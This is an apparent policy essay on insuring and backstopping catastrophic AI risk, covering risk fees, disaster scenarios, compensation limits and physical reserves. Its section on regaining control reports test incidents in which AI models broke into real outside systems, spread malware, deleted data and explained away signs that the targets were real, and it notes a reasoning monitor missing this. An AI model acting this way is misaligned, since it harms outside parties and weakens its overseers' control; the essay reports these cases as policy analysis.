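4. The fee reflects both estimates. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm would add $500 million.
5. If a covered disaster happens, the government pays. Some of the fees go to safety research.

Developers know the most about their own models, but they would pay less if they understated the risk. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004, to reward everyone who answers the survey. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

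Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a certain model's risk is high or low. Thirty say "high", and they predict that 40% of the group will agree with them. The other 70 say "low" and predict that 15% will say "high". In its simplest form, a person's score is

ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ) + Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ)

In the first term, *s*ₖ is the share of people who gave the same answer, and *p*ₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The second term compares the person's own predictions *q*ⱼ with the actual shares, summed over all possible answers.

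| | People who say "high" | People who say "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Group's average prediction of that share | 20% | 77% |
| Score for the answer | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.38 | −0.16 |

"High" wins because more people chose it than the group predicted. People have to answer before they know which answer will be more common than predicted, so each person has to guess. An expert who has seen evidence of danger expects 40% of the group to say "high". She also expects people without that evidence to predict less than 40%, so she thinks others will underestimate "high". Someone who has seen nothing alarming can reason the same way about "low". Each therefore expects to score best by telling the truth, provided that most other people do too.

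A developer facing a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars might still lie. Trout suggests much larger rewards, a panel made up mostly of independent experts, and heavy fines for collusion. Another option is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer would then have no reason to understate the risk, but it might overstate the risk to raise its rivals' fees.

The Bayesian Truth Serum can reveal what experts believe, but their beliefs may be badly wrong on a question that nobody has good evidence about. If some experts sincerely put the chance of the $5 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000 and others at 1 in 1,000, the fee could be $50 million or $5 billion. Trout accepts that the Bayesian Truth Serum needs more testing.

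A well-designed fee would still motivate precautions that liability cannot. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a $1 billion precaution because most of the $5 billion in expected harm fell on other people. If skipping it raised the fee by the full $5 billion, the developer would take the precaution, so the fee must depend on precautions. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave owners no reason to run a plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw, so the survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

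Trout offers the scheme as an alternative to Weil's proposal that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Trout doubts that juries can estimate how likely a catastrophe was and thinks the awards might be unconstitutional.

Trout recommends dividing the research money through quadratic financing, in which public funds top up private contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million, of which $20 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $5 million, the project gets $5 million and no top-up. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund. It also rewards a developer that secretly splits its $5 million among five front companies,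 so the government would have to check who was really paying.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

All these schemes need estimates of what an AI disaster would cost, but there are almost no past cases to base them on. One partial solution is the American terrorism programme's yearly "data call", in which the Treasury invents an attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this exercise and proposes that the government do the same for AI.

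In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and the time the cloud service takes to recover. Each insurer then estimates its losses and how much the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, modelled losses exceeded $240 billion.

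The exercise pays no claims, so it needs no trigger or capacity. Carpenter and colleagues put the terrorism programme's spending at only $4 million to $7 million a year. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers approved drills for AI attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). Such drills can show officials where their plans fail, but Carpenter and colleagues note that existing AI war games do not produce systematic estimates of losses.

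The theory is in a separate paper. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An insurer that relies on experience counts only the first group. Suppose ordinary AI incidents cost $2 billion a year. Scenario writers then describe a $200 billion disaster, to which underwriters give a 1% chance each year, and a $5 trillion disaster with a 0.1% chance. The expected yearly loss rises from $2 billion to

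$2 billion + 1% × $200 billion + 0.1% × $5 trillion = $9 billion

Disasters that nobody has imagined still count as zero, so the process would have to continue every year. Carpenter and colleagues also want different people to write the scenarios and price them. This seems wise, because someone who writes a vivid scenario may come to think it more likely than it is.

An AI version of the Treasury's current data call would need at least two changes. The Treasury now asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and setting a price requires both. It also asks insurers only about losses under their own policies. As more insurers exclude AI, the losses they report for an AI scenario would fall towards zero while the harm stayed the same, so the Treasury would have to ask about uninsured losses as well.

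Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger and vaguer than a car bomb, and that one disaster might set off others. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from an epidemic or a power failure, whether or not AI caused it. This is convincing for losses up to the scale of past disasters, but underwriters have no relevant experience with permanent loss of control over AI systems. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. It might, but in the example above, underwriting more than quadrupled the estimate.

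### Who decides that an AI catastrophe has happened?

CSIS wants Congress to define three things in advance: the kind of model failure that counts, the minimum loss, and the official who certifies the event. It warns that lawsuits over whether an event qualifies could otherwise take up the scheme's first decade. Its main example is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The drugmaker Merck was one of them, and its dispute with its insurers involved about $1.4 billion. The insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and Western governments had blamed the attack on Russia's military. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, including on appeal in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

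An AI disaster could be hard to classify. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses an American model to write malware that shuts down hospitals. If this is an act of war, most insurance policies exclude it. If it is terrorism, the existing federal scheme may share the loss. If it is a failure of the model's safeguards, an AI backstop might pay. Hospitals would wait for payment while insurers and governments argued over which it was.

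Even without an attacker, the cause may be unclear, because an agent's mistake could come from the underlying model or from the software and instructions that a customer added. Trout and colleagues explain how investigators could tell which was at fault, for instance by running the same request on the model alone. Investigators would need detailed records of what the agent did. Without those records, Trout and colleagues think an insurer could not enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model. A backstop that paid only for such faults would have the same difficulty.

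A vague trigger would instead tempt insurers to allege that AI was involved in a loss, since the government would then pay. CSIS criticises the insurer Berkley for using similarly broad wording to exclude claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI, because a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentions AI.

If the Treasury Secretary certified AI catastrophes, as the Secretary already does for terrorist attacks, there might be a conflict of interest, because the Secretary might also be trying to calm the markets or be responsible for a government stake in the developer at fault. An independent body could be more impartial but might be slower. Congress could reduce the delay by adapting Reti and Weil's two-step trigger. Once losses passed a set amount, the government would make advance payments to victims and later recover the money from whoever was found liable. The government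 would sometimes pay for disasters that AI had not caused, but hospitals could reopen before the legal disputes were resolved.

### Inspection before any disaster

In return for a promise to pay, the government could require developers to meet security standards, disclose incidents and pay premiums. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could also give insurers summaries of classified test results that no private tester could produce, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

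Some insurers and lawmakers are already trying out inspection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents only if they pass an audit against its standard, with new tests every quarter. Connecticut will license up to five private organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot that starts in July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. A draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to undergo such a check every six months.

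Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Credit rating agencies worked this way before 2008, and bond issuers shopped around for a good rating. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers relying on the results would have their own money at risk. Licensing should help with the worst conflicts of interest. The point about insurers is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether the accident costs $50 million or $5 trillion, so it has little reason to look hard for the larger danger.

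The people who recommend inspection often stand to gain from it. Trout, Kvist, Dattani and one other co-author of the July 2026 report work for AIUC, and others work for insurers and brokers that could sell the cover. Two more work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit from a public backstop. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper, as the paper discloses. Trout, however, was an independent researcher when he proposed the compulsory fee in 2024, before he joined AIUC. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says that he also completed the research behind that article before joining. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but it would be useful to have more views from people without a financial stake.

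The historical evidence for inspection is mixed. Trout and colleagues credit insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, after states made insurance for injured workers compulsory. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed. The more recent case of cyber insurance is less encouraging. According to CSIS, cyber insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

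Fees and inspections could lower the risk of even the worst outcomes, which no government could pay for. They would work better if someone could also block a model. Insurers usually have this power, because a ship or building that nobody will insure stays out of use. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* regards stopping AI development for lack of insurance as a hollow victory, and its fallback would force insurers to cover even a developer with a dangerous model, though at a higher price.

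## Why might no payment make good the worst AI catastrophes?

People who doubt that a public backstop could cover the worst AI disasters often put their objection in one sentence: no payment could make such a loss good. The sentence combines five claims:

1. The bill would be too large.
2. Money cannot replace what people would lose.
3. A promise to pay would not stop the harm from spreading, as it can in a bank run.
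4. The disaster would also disable the state that made the promise.
5. Nobody outside the disaster would be left to help.

Few people would deny that these claims hold for extinction (class 4) or say that they all hold for bounded damage to property and business (class 2). Mass death in a society that still has a working government (class 3) is harder to judge, because only some of the claims hold.

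### The size of the bill

American agencies put a money value on preventing a death when they decide, for instance, whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. The most recent value, for 2025, is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The table multiplies this value by three death tolls. For comparison, the last column uses the 9/11 fund's average award of about $2 million per death. Federal revenue was $5.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives 2026 forecasts of $32.64 trillion for American output and about $128 trillion for world output.

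| Deaths | At the official value | Compared with federal revenue | Compared with US output | Compared with world output | At the 9/11 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $142 billion | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 2.6 times | 44% | 11% | $2 trillion |
| 10 million | $142 trillion | 26 times | 4.4 times | 1.1 times | $20 trillion |

Private insurers would run out of capital early. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion. Compensating for about 77,000 deaths at the official value of a statistical life would use up that amount.

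But the official value measures what people would pay to reduce a small risk, not what would compensate them for dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for $14.2 million, and most would refuse any sum. The department also adjusts the value for prices and real incomes, which is why it has risen from $9.1 million in 2012. If a catastrophe made the country poorer, the same method would put a lower value on each death, even though the people who died would have lost just as much.

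So the table's second column roughly measures how much prevention would have been worth, not what a government would owe. How much a government pays after a disaster is a political choice, and the 9/11 awards were generous by historical standards.

A working American government could probably finance the middle row even at the official value. It already owes more than $40 trillion and spent $1.36 trillion on interest in 2026, an average rate of about 3.4%. At that rate, borrowing another $14.2 trillion would cost about $480 billion a year, or 9% of federal revenue. That would hurt, but it would bring the debt to about 1.7 times the country's annual output, and Britain owed roughly two and a half times its output after the Second World War and did not default.

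But lenders would refuse long before the government had borrowed the $142 trillion in the bottom row, because interest would take nearly 90% of federal revenue and total debt would be more than five times output. At the 9/11 average, ten million deaths would cost $680 billion a year in interest, or about 13% of revenue. These percentages understate the burden, because they assume that revenue would not fall after a disaster that killed about 3% of the population.

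Compensation moves money between people in the same country, so it works best when most of them have lost nothing. If every family had lost someone, each would pay about as much in taxes as it received, and compensation would achieve very little, however large the payments.

The size of a catastrophe alone therefore rules out full payment only well inside class 3, somewhere between one million and ten million American deaths. A poorer country, or one that borrows in a foreign currency, would reach its limit at a much lower death toll.

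### What money does not replace

In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977), the economists Philip Cook and Daniel Graham concluded that a sensible person insuring something irreplaceable would usually buy far less insurance than it would take to leave her as happy as she was before losing it.

Suppose a pianist has $900,000, counting her future earnings, and faces a 10% chance of an accident that would destroy her hand and cost her $500,000 of those earnings. Her well-being is the square root of her wealth, measured in thousands of dollars, plus 10 if her hand works. An insurer charges her only the average cost of her claims, so each $1 of cover costs 10 cents.

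| Cover she buys | Premium | Well-being without the accident | Well-being after it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | 39.15 | 29.15 | 38.15 |
| $1,160,000 | $116,000 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

The middle policy is best for her. It replaces all the money she would lose, though she is still much worse off after the accident. The largest policy would also make up for the hand, but she would have to give up money while healthy to be rich while injured, and on average she would be no better off than with no insurance.

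In general, a person who can buy insurance at a fair price chooses cover so that

*u*′(*w*₁) = *v*′(*w*₀)

where *u* is her well-being from wealth *w*₁ if she keeps the irreplaceable thing, *v* is her well-being from wealth *w*₀ if she loses it, and the dash means the benefit of one more dollar. For a car or a warehouse, a dollar is equally useful in both cases only when she is equally well off in both. For a hand or a child, a dollar can be equally useful in both cases while *v* is far below *u*. An injury that brings nursing costs would make her want more cover, and one that left her less able to enjoy money would make her want less.

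Death is an extreme case because the person who suffers the loss cannot spend the payment. Parents buy life insurance to replace their income for their children, but few try to insure what their lives are worth to themselves. This suggests that a public scheme that replaces lost income and adds a modest fixed sum, as the 9/11 fund did, is fairly close to what people would have chosen beforehand. Such a scheme can't make up for the loss of the life itself, but that doesn't make it a failure, because the money still matters a great deal to a family with a mortgage and no earner.

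By the same reasoning, prevention is worth more than the average financial loss it avoids. The pianist would pay up to about $107,000 to eliminate the risk, more than twice her average financial loss of $50,000. Likewise, a government that compared AI safety spending only with the compensation it expected to pay would spend too little.

Disasters that don't kill people directly can also cause irreplaceable losses. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s. Even 20 years later, their yearly risk of death was 10% to 15% higher than that of similar workers. The financial rescues since 1933 probably left many such losses, along with output and jobs that were never restored. No government has ever made good a banking crisis in the sense of undoing all the harm.

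Of the five claims, this one begins to hold earliest. It applies to some class 2 damage, such as when an AI agent publishes medical records, since nobody can make them secret again. In class 3 it applies to every death, however many people the disaster kills. This limits what we can expect compensation to achieve, but it would be a poor reason to withhold compensation.

### Whether a promise can stop the harm

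A guarantee can end a bank run because depositors stop withdrawing their money once they believe it is safe. But a virus spreads the same way whether or not a government has promised to compensate its victims.

Money can still affect an epidemic by changing how people behave. Suppose each infected person infects two others. The tenth round of infections then has 1,024 new cases for every original one. If sick pay persuades enough people to stay at home that each infects only 1.5 others, the tenth round has about 58. There is some evidence that sick pay reduces infections. Stefan Pichler and colleagues found that after Congress introduced emergency sick leave in 2020, states where workers gained new rights to it had about 400 fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per state per day. Governments also pay poultry farmers for birds they have to cull, partly so that farmers report bird flu instead of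 hiding it.

These payments differ from a deposit guarantee in two ways. They work only if the government spends the money, whereas the best deposit guarantee costs nothing because nobody uses it. They also reduce the harm without ending it, unless they bring the number of new infections per case below one.

An AI system that is causing damage has even less reason to care whether its victims will receive money. Some researchers think that a system with its own aims might respond to a promise made to it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that if AI systems could own property and make enforceable contracts, they would have something to lose by attacking people. These rights might help with a system that needs human cooperation and trusts the courts, but they would do little once a system could take what it wanted.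 The proposal also doesn't address compensation for victims.

A public promise can still calm the people around a disaster. After an AI-assisted attack on a port, insurers might cancel cover, banks might cut credit, and firms hundreds of miles away might stop trading. A credible guarantee could prevent many of these reactions, as the guarantees for airlines did in 2001. In class 2, such reactions may account for most of the total loss. In class 3, a promise would reduce the panic but not remove its cause, so the claim that no payment can make good the loss is true of the deaths but largely false of the economic damage that follows. In class 4, there is no separate panic worth calming.

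### When the disaster disables the state

Trout remarks in a footnote to his 2024 proposal for a compulsory fee that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, as a company is when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Governments usually have a financial reason to charge for disaster risks in advance, because they expect to pay for relief later. They have no such reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay for relief afterwards.

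A treasury could sell cover against human extinction at any price and be certain of never paying a claim. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout describes the premiums for such cover as effectively a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity may do to others. The fee could still make developers more careful, but calling the arrangement insurance would be misleading.

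A guarantee loses value gradually as the state behind it becomes less able to pay, and it is worthless if the state collapses. Suppose a government promises $5 trillion after a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the government could always pay, the promise would be worth $5 billion a year on average. If the disaster would leave it unable to pay in six cases out of ten, the promise is worth only $2 billion a year. Traders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is most likely to fail when the guarantee falls due.

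States have survived enormous losses of life, which is some reassurance. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people of England in 1348 and 1349, but the king's government kept issuing orders, including one in 1349 meant to hold down wages. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and still had a working government afterwards.

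West Germany managed to share out losses even after the war had badly damaged the country and its predecessor state had collapsed. Under a 1952 law, people who still had property owed a levy of half its 1948 value, payable over about 30 years. The money went to people who had lost their homes to bombing or had been driven out of territory further east. The payments covered only part of their losses, and fast economic growth made the levy easier to bear. The scheme worked because the damage was uneven and officials still had records of who owned what.

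A modern state may be more fragile in one respect than England was in 1349, when few systems could fail all at once. A treasury now depends on electricity, computer networks and electronic payments. A disaster that killed relatively few people but destroyed the tax and payment records might weaken a government's promise more than a much deadlier one that left those records intact.

Loss of control over AI systems could also leave the state unable to pay, even if nobody died. In a sudden loss of control, AI systems seize or corrupt the networks officials use to collect taxes, send payments and give orders. The government still exists and may have money in its accounts, but nobody carries out its decisions.

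In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower version of such a catastrophe. Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would depend much less on citizens, who might then struggle to influence them. The state could be richer than ever and able to afford any compensation scheme, but the people who had lost out would have no way to make it pay. The process is speculative, and voters and courts might resist it. Still, a backstop requires both money and someone able to enforce the promise to pay.

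In class 3, payment could make good most disasters that people have experienced, but not one that destroys the government along with its citizens. No payment could make good a permanent loss of control or extinction, almost by definition.

### Who would be left outside

When Ireland could no longer borrow, other European states and the International Monetary Fund lent it money. After the Second World War, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, roughly 5% of one year's American output. In both cases someone outside the disaster still had resources and a reason to share them.

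A small country can get outside help more easily than a large one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it has fewer outsiders to turn to than Ireland had. The IMF can lend about $1 trillion, which is 7% of the $14.2 trillion in the table. Lending the full $14.2 trillion would take about 15% of the rest of the world's annual output. Other countries could do that over several years, but probably not if they were dealing with the same disaster.

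An engineered virus or an AI system that spread through the internet would probably cross borders. In 2021, when the pandemic had left nearly every country needing help at once, the IMF created $650 billion of reserve assets for its members. It divided them by each country's stake in the Fund, so most went to richer countries. The reserves helped some governments buy imports, but they could not add to the world's supply of doctors or factories.

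Future taxpayers are usually the largest group outside a disaster who can help pay for it. Governments pay for wars and pandemics mainly by borrowing, which passes part of the cost to later taxpayers. This works even if every country has suffered, as long as lenders expect those taxpayers to be numerous and reasonably well off. This ability to borrow is the main reason a global class 3 disaster would still leave the world some means of paying.

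Extinction would leave no taxpayers to fund compensation and no one to receive it. Permanent loss of control to AI systems might leave people alive, but they could not promise anyone a share of future income because they would not control it. The AI systems that did control it might provide for people generously, but no court could compel them to.

A class 3 disaster therefore still leaves some outside payers, but fewer the more countries it hits. Only in class 4 are there none.

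### Does a tiny chance of ruin outweigh everything else?

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem" about how much people today should be willing to pay to deliver one extra dollar to a future that might turn out very badly. He was writing about climate change, but the mathematics applies to any catastrophe whose likelihood people have to estimate from little evidence.

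A dollar is worth more to someone who has almost nothing. In a common model, if consumption falls to a fraction *c* of its present level, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η) times as much as it is today, where η measures how quickly the value of money rises as people get poorer. The amount worth paying now is the average over all possible futures,

E[*c*^(−η)]

With η = 2, a fall to a tenth of present consumption makes a dollar 100 times as valuable. The next table shows what three possible falls add to the average, first if the chance of a worse fall shrinks slowly and then if it shrinks quickly.

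| Consumption falls to | Value of a dollar | Chance (slow) | Adds | Chance (quick) | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The worst futures hardly matter if their probability falls quickly as the harm grows. If it falls slowly enough, each worse future adds more to the expected harm than the one before, and the total has no limit. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman proved that having only limited data on how variable the future is produces a fat tail, even for people who believe that the underlying process is an ordinary bell curve. The amount worth paying is then infinite.

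He showed that the total becomes finite if one sets a lower limit on consumption, which he linked to a value of life for civilisation as a whole. The total then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows, and much less on the details of economics or climate science. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem assumes not only a fat tail but also that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who valued money this way would give up almost all they had to remove the smallest chance of extinction, but societies spend very little on risks such as asteroids. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of a dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The theorem also doesn't help a government divide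 its budget among pandemics, nuclear war and AI if each justifies unlimited spending.

Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that nobody should base a budget on the infinite result. Weitzman's more modest point survives their criticism. If the worst cases determine the answer, more data about ordinary cases won't settle it. His theorem is awkward for a public backstop, however, because it puts the highest value on a dollar that is sure to arrive in a ruined world, where a government is least able to deliver one. The theorem is therefore a better argument for preventing such futures than for insuring against them.

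How much prevention is worth also depends on how likely class 4 is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, while many others thought it negligible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for calculating them.

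This is a serious objection to basing a large fee on any one person's estimate of the chance of extinction. But someone who puts that chance at one in a million can still agree with someone who puts it at one in ten that nobody would be left to collect a payment afterwards.

### When people can regain control

Loss of control can be temporary, and four incidents at Anthropic were mild examples. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. Each was told it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly.

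- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
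- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

The direct harm belongs in class 2. Anthropic told the affected parties, and ordinary compensation could cover most of their losses, but not the lost privacy of the copied data. Each model worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. People could study the records afterwards, change the models' training and add new safeguards. These facts give good reason to think that the first AI system to escape its limits need not cause a class 4 disaster.

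Anthropic first thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because in most replays it continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the research model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

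Better test security would have prevented these four incidents but would not remove the underlying behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

A loss of control stays in class 2 or 3 only if people notice it in time to stop the system and repair the damage. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including those that Anthropic uses on its public models but had switched off for the tests.

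Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 old test runs. That search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January and was not discovered until August. The seven-month delay did little harm because the test had ended long before. A system that had copied itself to computers outside Anthropic's control could have used those months to make itself much harder to stop.

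## What could the state hold ready instead of money?

A central bank can stop a bank run because it can create money faster than depositors can withdraw it, but nobody can create nurses or vaccines that quickly. A government can instead keep an in-kind reserve of goods, staff, legal powers and spare capacity, ready to limit physical harm. Unlike compensation, this reserve can keep people alive. However, much of it has to exist before the disaster begins, and help that depends on factories or laboratories can take months.

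| Help | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Restoring power by hand after a cyberattack, Ukraine, 2015 | Up to 6 hours |
| Large deliveries of masks after the first bulk order, United States, 2020 | About 7 weeks |
| Restoring hospital computers after a ransomware attack, Ireland, 2021 | 4 months |
| Authorising a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence | 11 months |

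### A run on masks

A stockpile can sometimes work like a deposit guarantee. Suppose an outbreak begins, 1,000 hospitals each need 10,000 masks, and suppliers have 15 million, which is enough for everyone. If each hospital fears a shortage and orders 30,000, the orders come to 30 million and half of them go unfilled. But if the government holds another 15 million masks and every hospital knows it, no hospital has a reason to over-order, and the government may not have to hand out any.

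Now suppose the outbreak is so bad that each hospital really does need 50,000 masks. Together the hospitals need 50 million, and only 30 million exist. A central bank could create the missing 20 million if they were dollars, but the government has to wait for factories to make masks.

The United States was in this second position in 2020. During the 2009 flu pandemic, it had handed out 85 million N95 respirators (masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles) from its Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of drugs and medical supplies. It never substantially replaced them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. About 13 million were left when COVID-19 arrived, and officials estimated that health workers might need up to 3.5 billion in a severe year. Fortune (2020) reported that the health department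 placed its first bulk order on 12 March, and that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April, after the expected peak.

The health department's inspector general later found that staff had distributed their limited supplies effectively but could not meet demand. The inspector general's report, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*, recommended making the stockpile less dependent on foreign suppliers and on firms that keep little spare stock. The department had carried out all six recommendations by January 2025.

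The government tends to fund the stockpile after a disaster. It allocated $6.1 billion of pandemic relief to the stockpile in 2020 and 2021, compared with nearly $5 billion for all other supplies from 2015 to 2021, according to Healthcare Dive. That is more than four times as much per year. Officials also did not complete the annual reviews meant to guide purchases for the 2020 to 2022 budget years, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022).

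This neglect is understandable, because stockpiles look wasteful in a decade without an emergency. A deposit guarantee costs little while nobody uses it, but a government has to buy masks, store them and replace them when they expire.

Masks are still one of the better reserves against an engineered virus, because they work against anything airborne, including germs nobody has identified yet. A reusable rubber respirator costs roughly $30. Thirty million would cost about $900 million and would be enough for most of the people who keep hospitals, power plants and food shops running.

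### Vaccines in eleven months

In April 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to get COVID-19 vaccines developed, made and distributed quickly. It signed contracts with six companies. Much of the money went towards preparing factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked (WGCU, 2021).

Paying early for several vaccines is expensive but makes it more likely that at least one will work. If each of six vaccines has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. By January 2022, regulators had authorised three of the six vaccines the US government had ordered, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). By October 2021, the government had ordered 1.7 billion doses, including 500 million from the three companies whose vaccines it could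 not yet use.

The programme's scientific leader had promised a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. A manufacturing consultant told WGCU that the companies could never have made that many in time. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. By the end of the year, around 350,000 Americans had died of Covid-19 and only about 3 million had received a dose. Supply caught up in 2021, and by September the government had acquired 673 million doses, enough for 373 million people.

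The departments had committed at least $29.8 billion by that time, less than 1% of what the government spent on pandemic relief. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated that the vaccines had saved more than 3 million lives in the United States by late 2022, while John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million for the whole world by 2024. Even if the American figure were only 300,000, the government would have spent about $100,000 for each death prevented, compared with the $14.2 million at which it officially values preventing one. The government's spending doesn't deserve all the credit, since Pfizer paid to develop its own vaccine, though it had a large advance order from the government.

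Scientists also had a head start from years of work on related coronaviruses. They still have no HIV vaccine after four decades. An attacker who used AI to design a virus might choose one against which scientists have no head start.

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. Suppose a virus starts with 100 infections and doubles every week, and nobody changes their behaviour. After 100 days it has infected about 2 million people, and after 22 weeks it has infected as many people as live in the United States. A vaccine that takes eleven months would come far too late, so masks and other measures would have to slow the virus in the meantime.

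### Working without computers

If an AI system, or an attacker using one, disabled computer networks, essential services would need a way to run without them. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and operated the switches by hand, restoring electricity to most customers within hours. The older equipment helped, because a fully automated grid might not have had manual switches.

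Payments need a fallback too. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many card terminals stopped working, but people with cash could still buy food. The Swedish government advises households to keep enough cash for at least a week. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for letting people buy essentials by card when the network is down.

Hospitals find it harder to work without computers. Switching to paper prevents a much worse disaster, but some patients still die. After criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service in May 2021, staff worked with pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that similar attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 led to the deaths of 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

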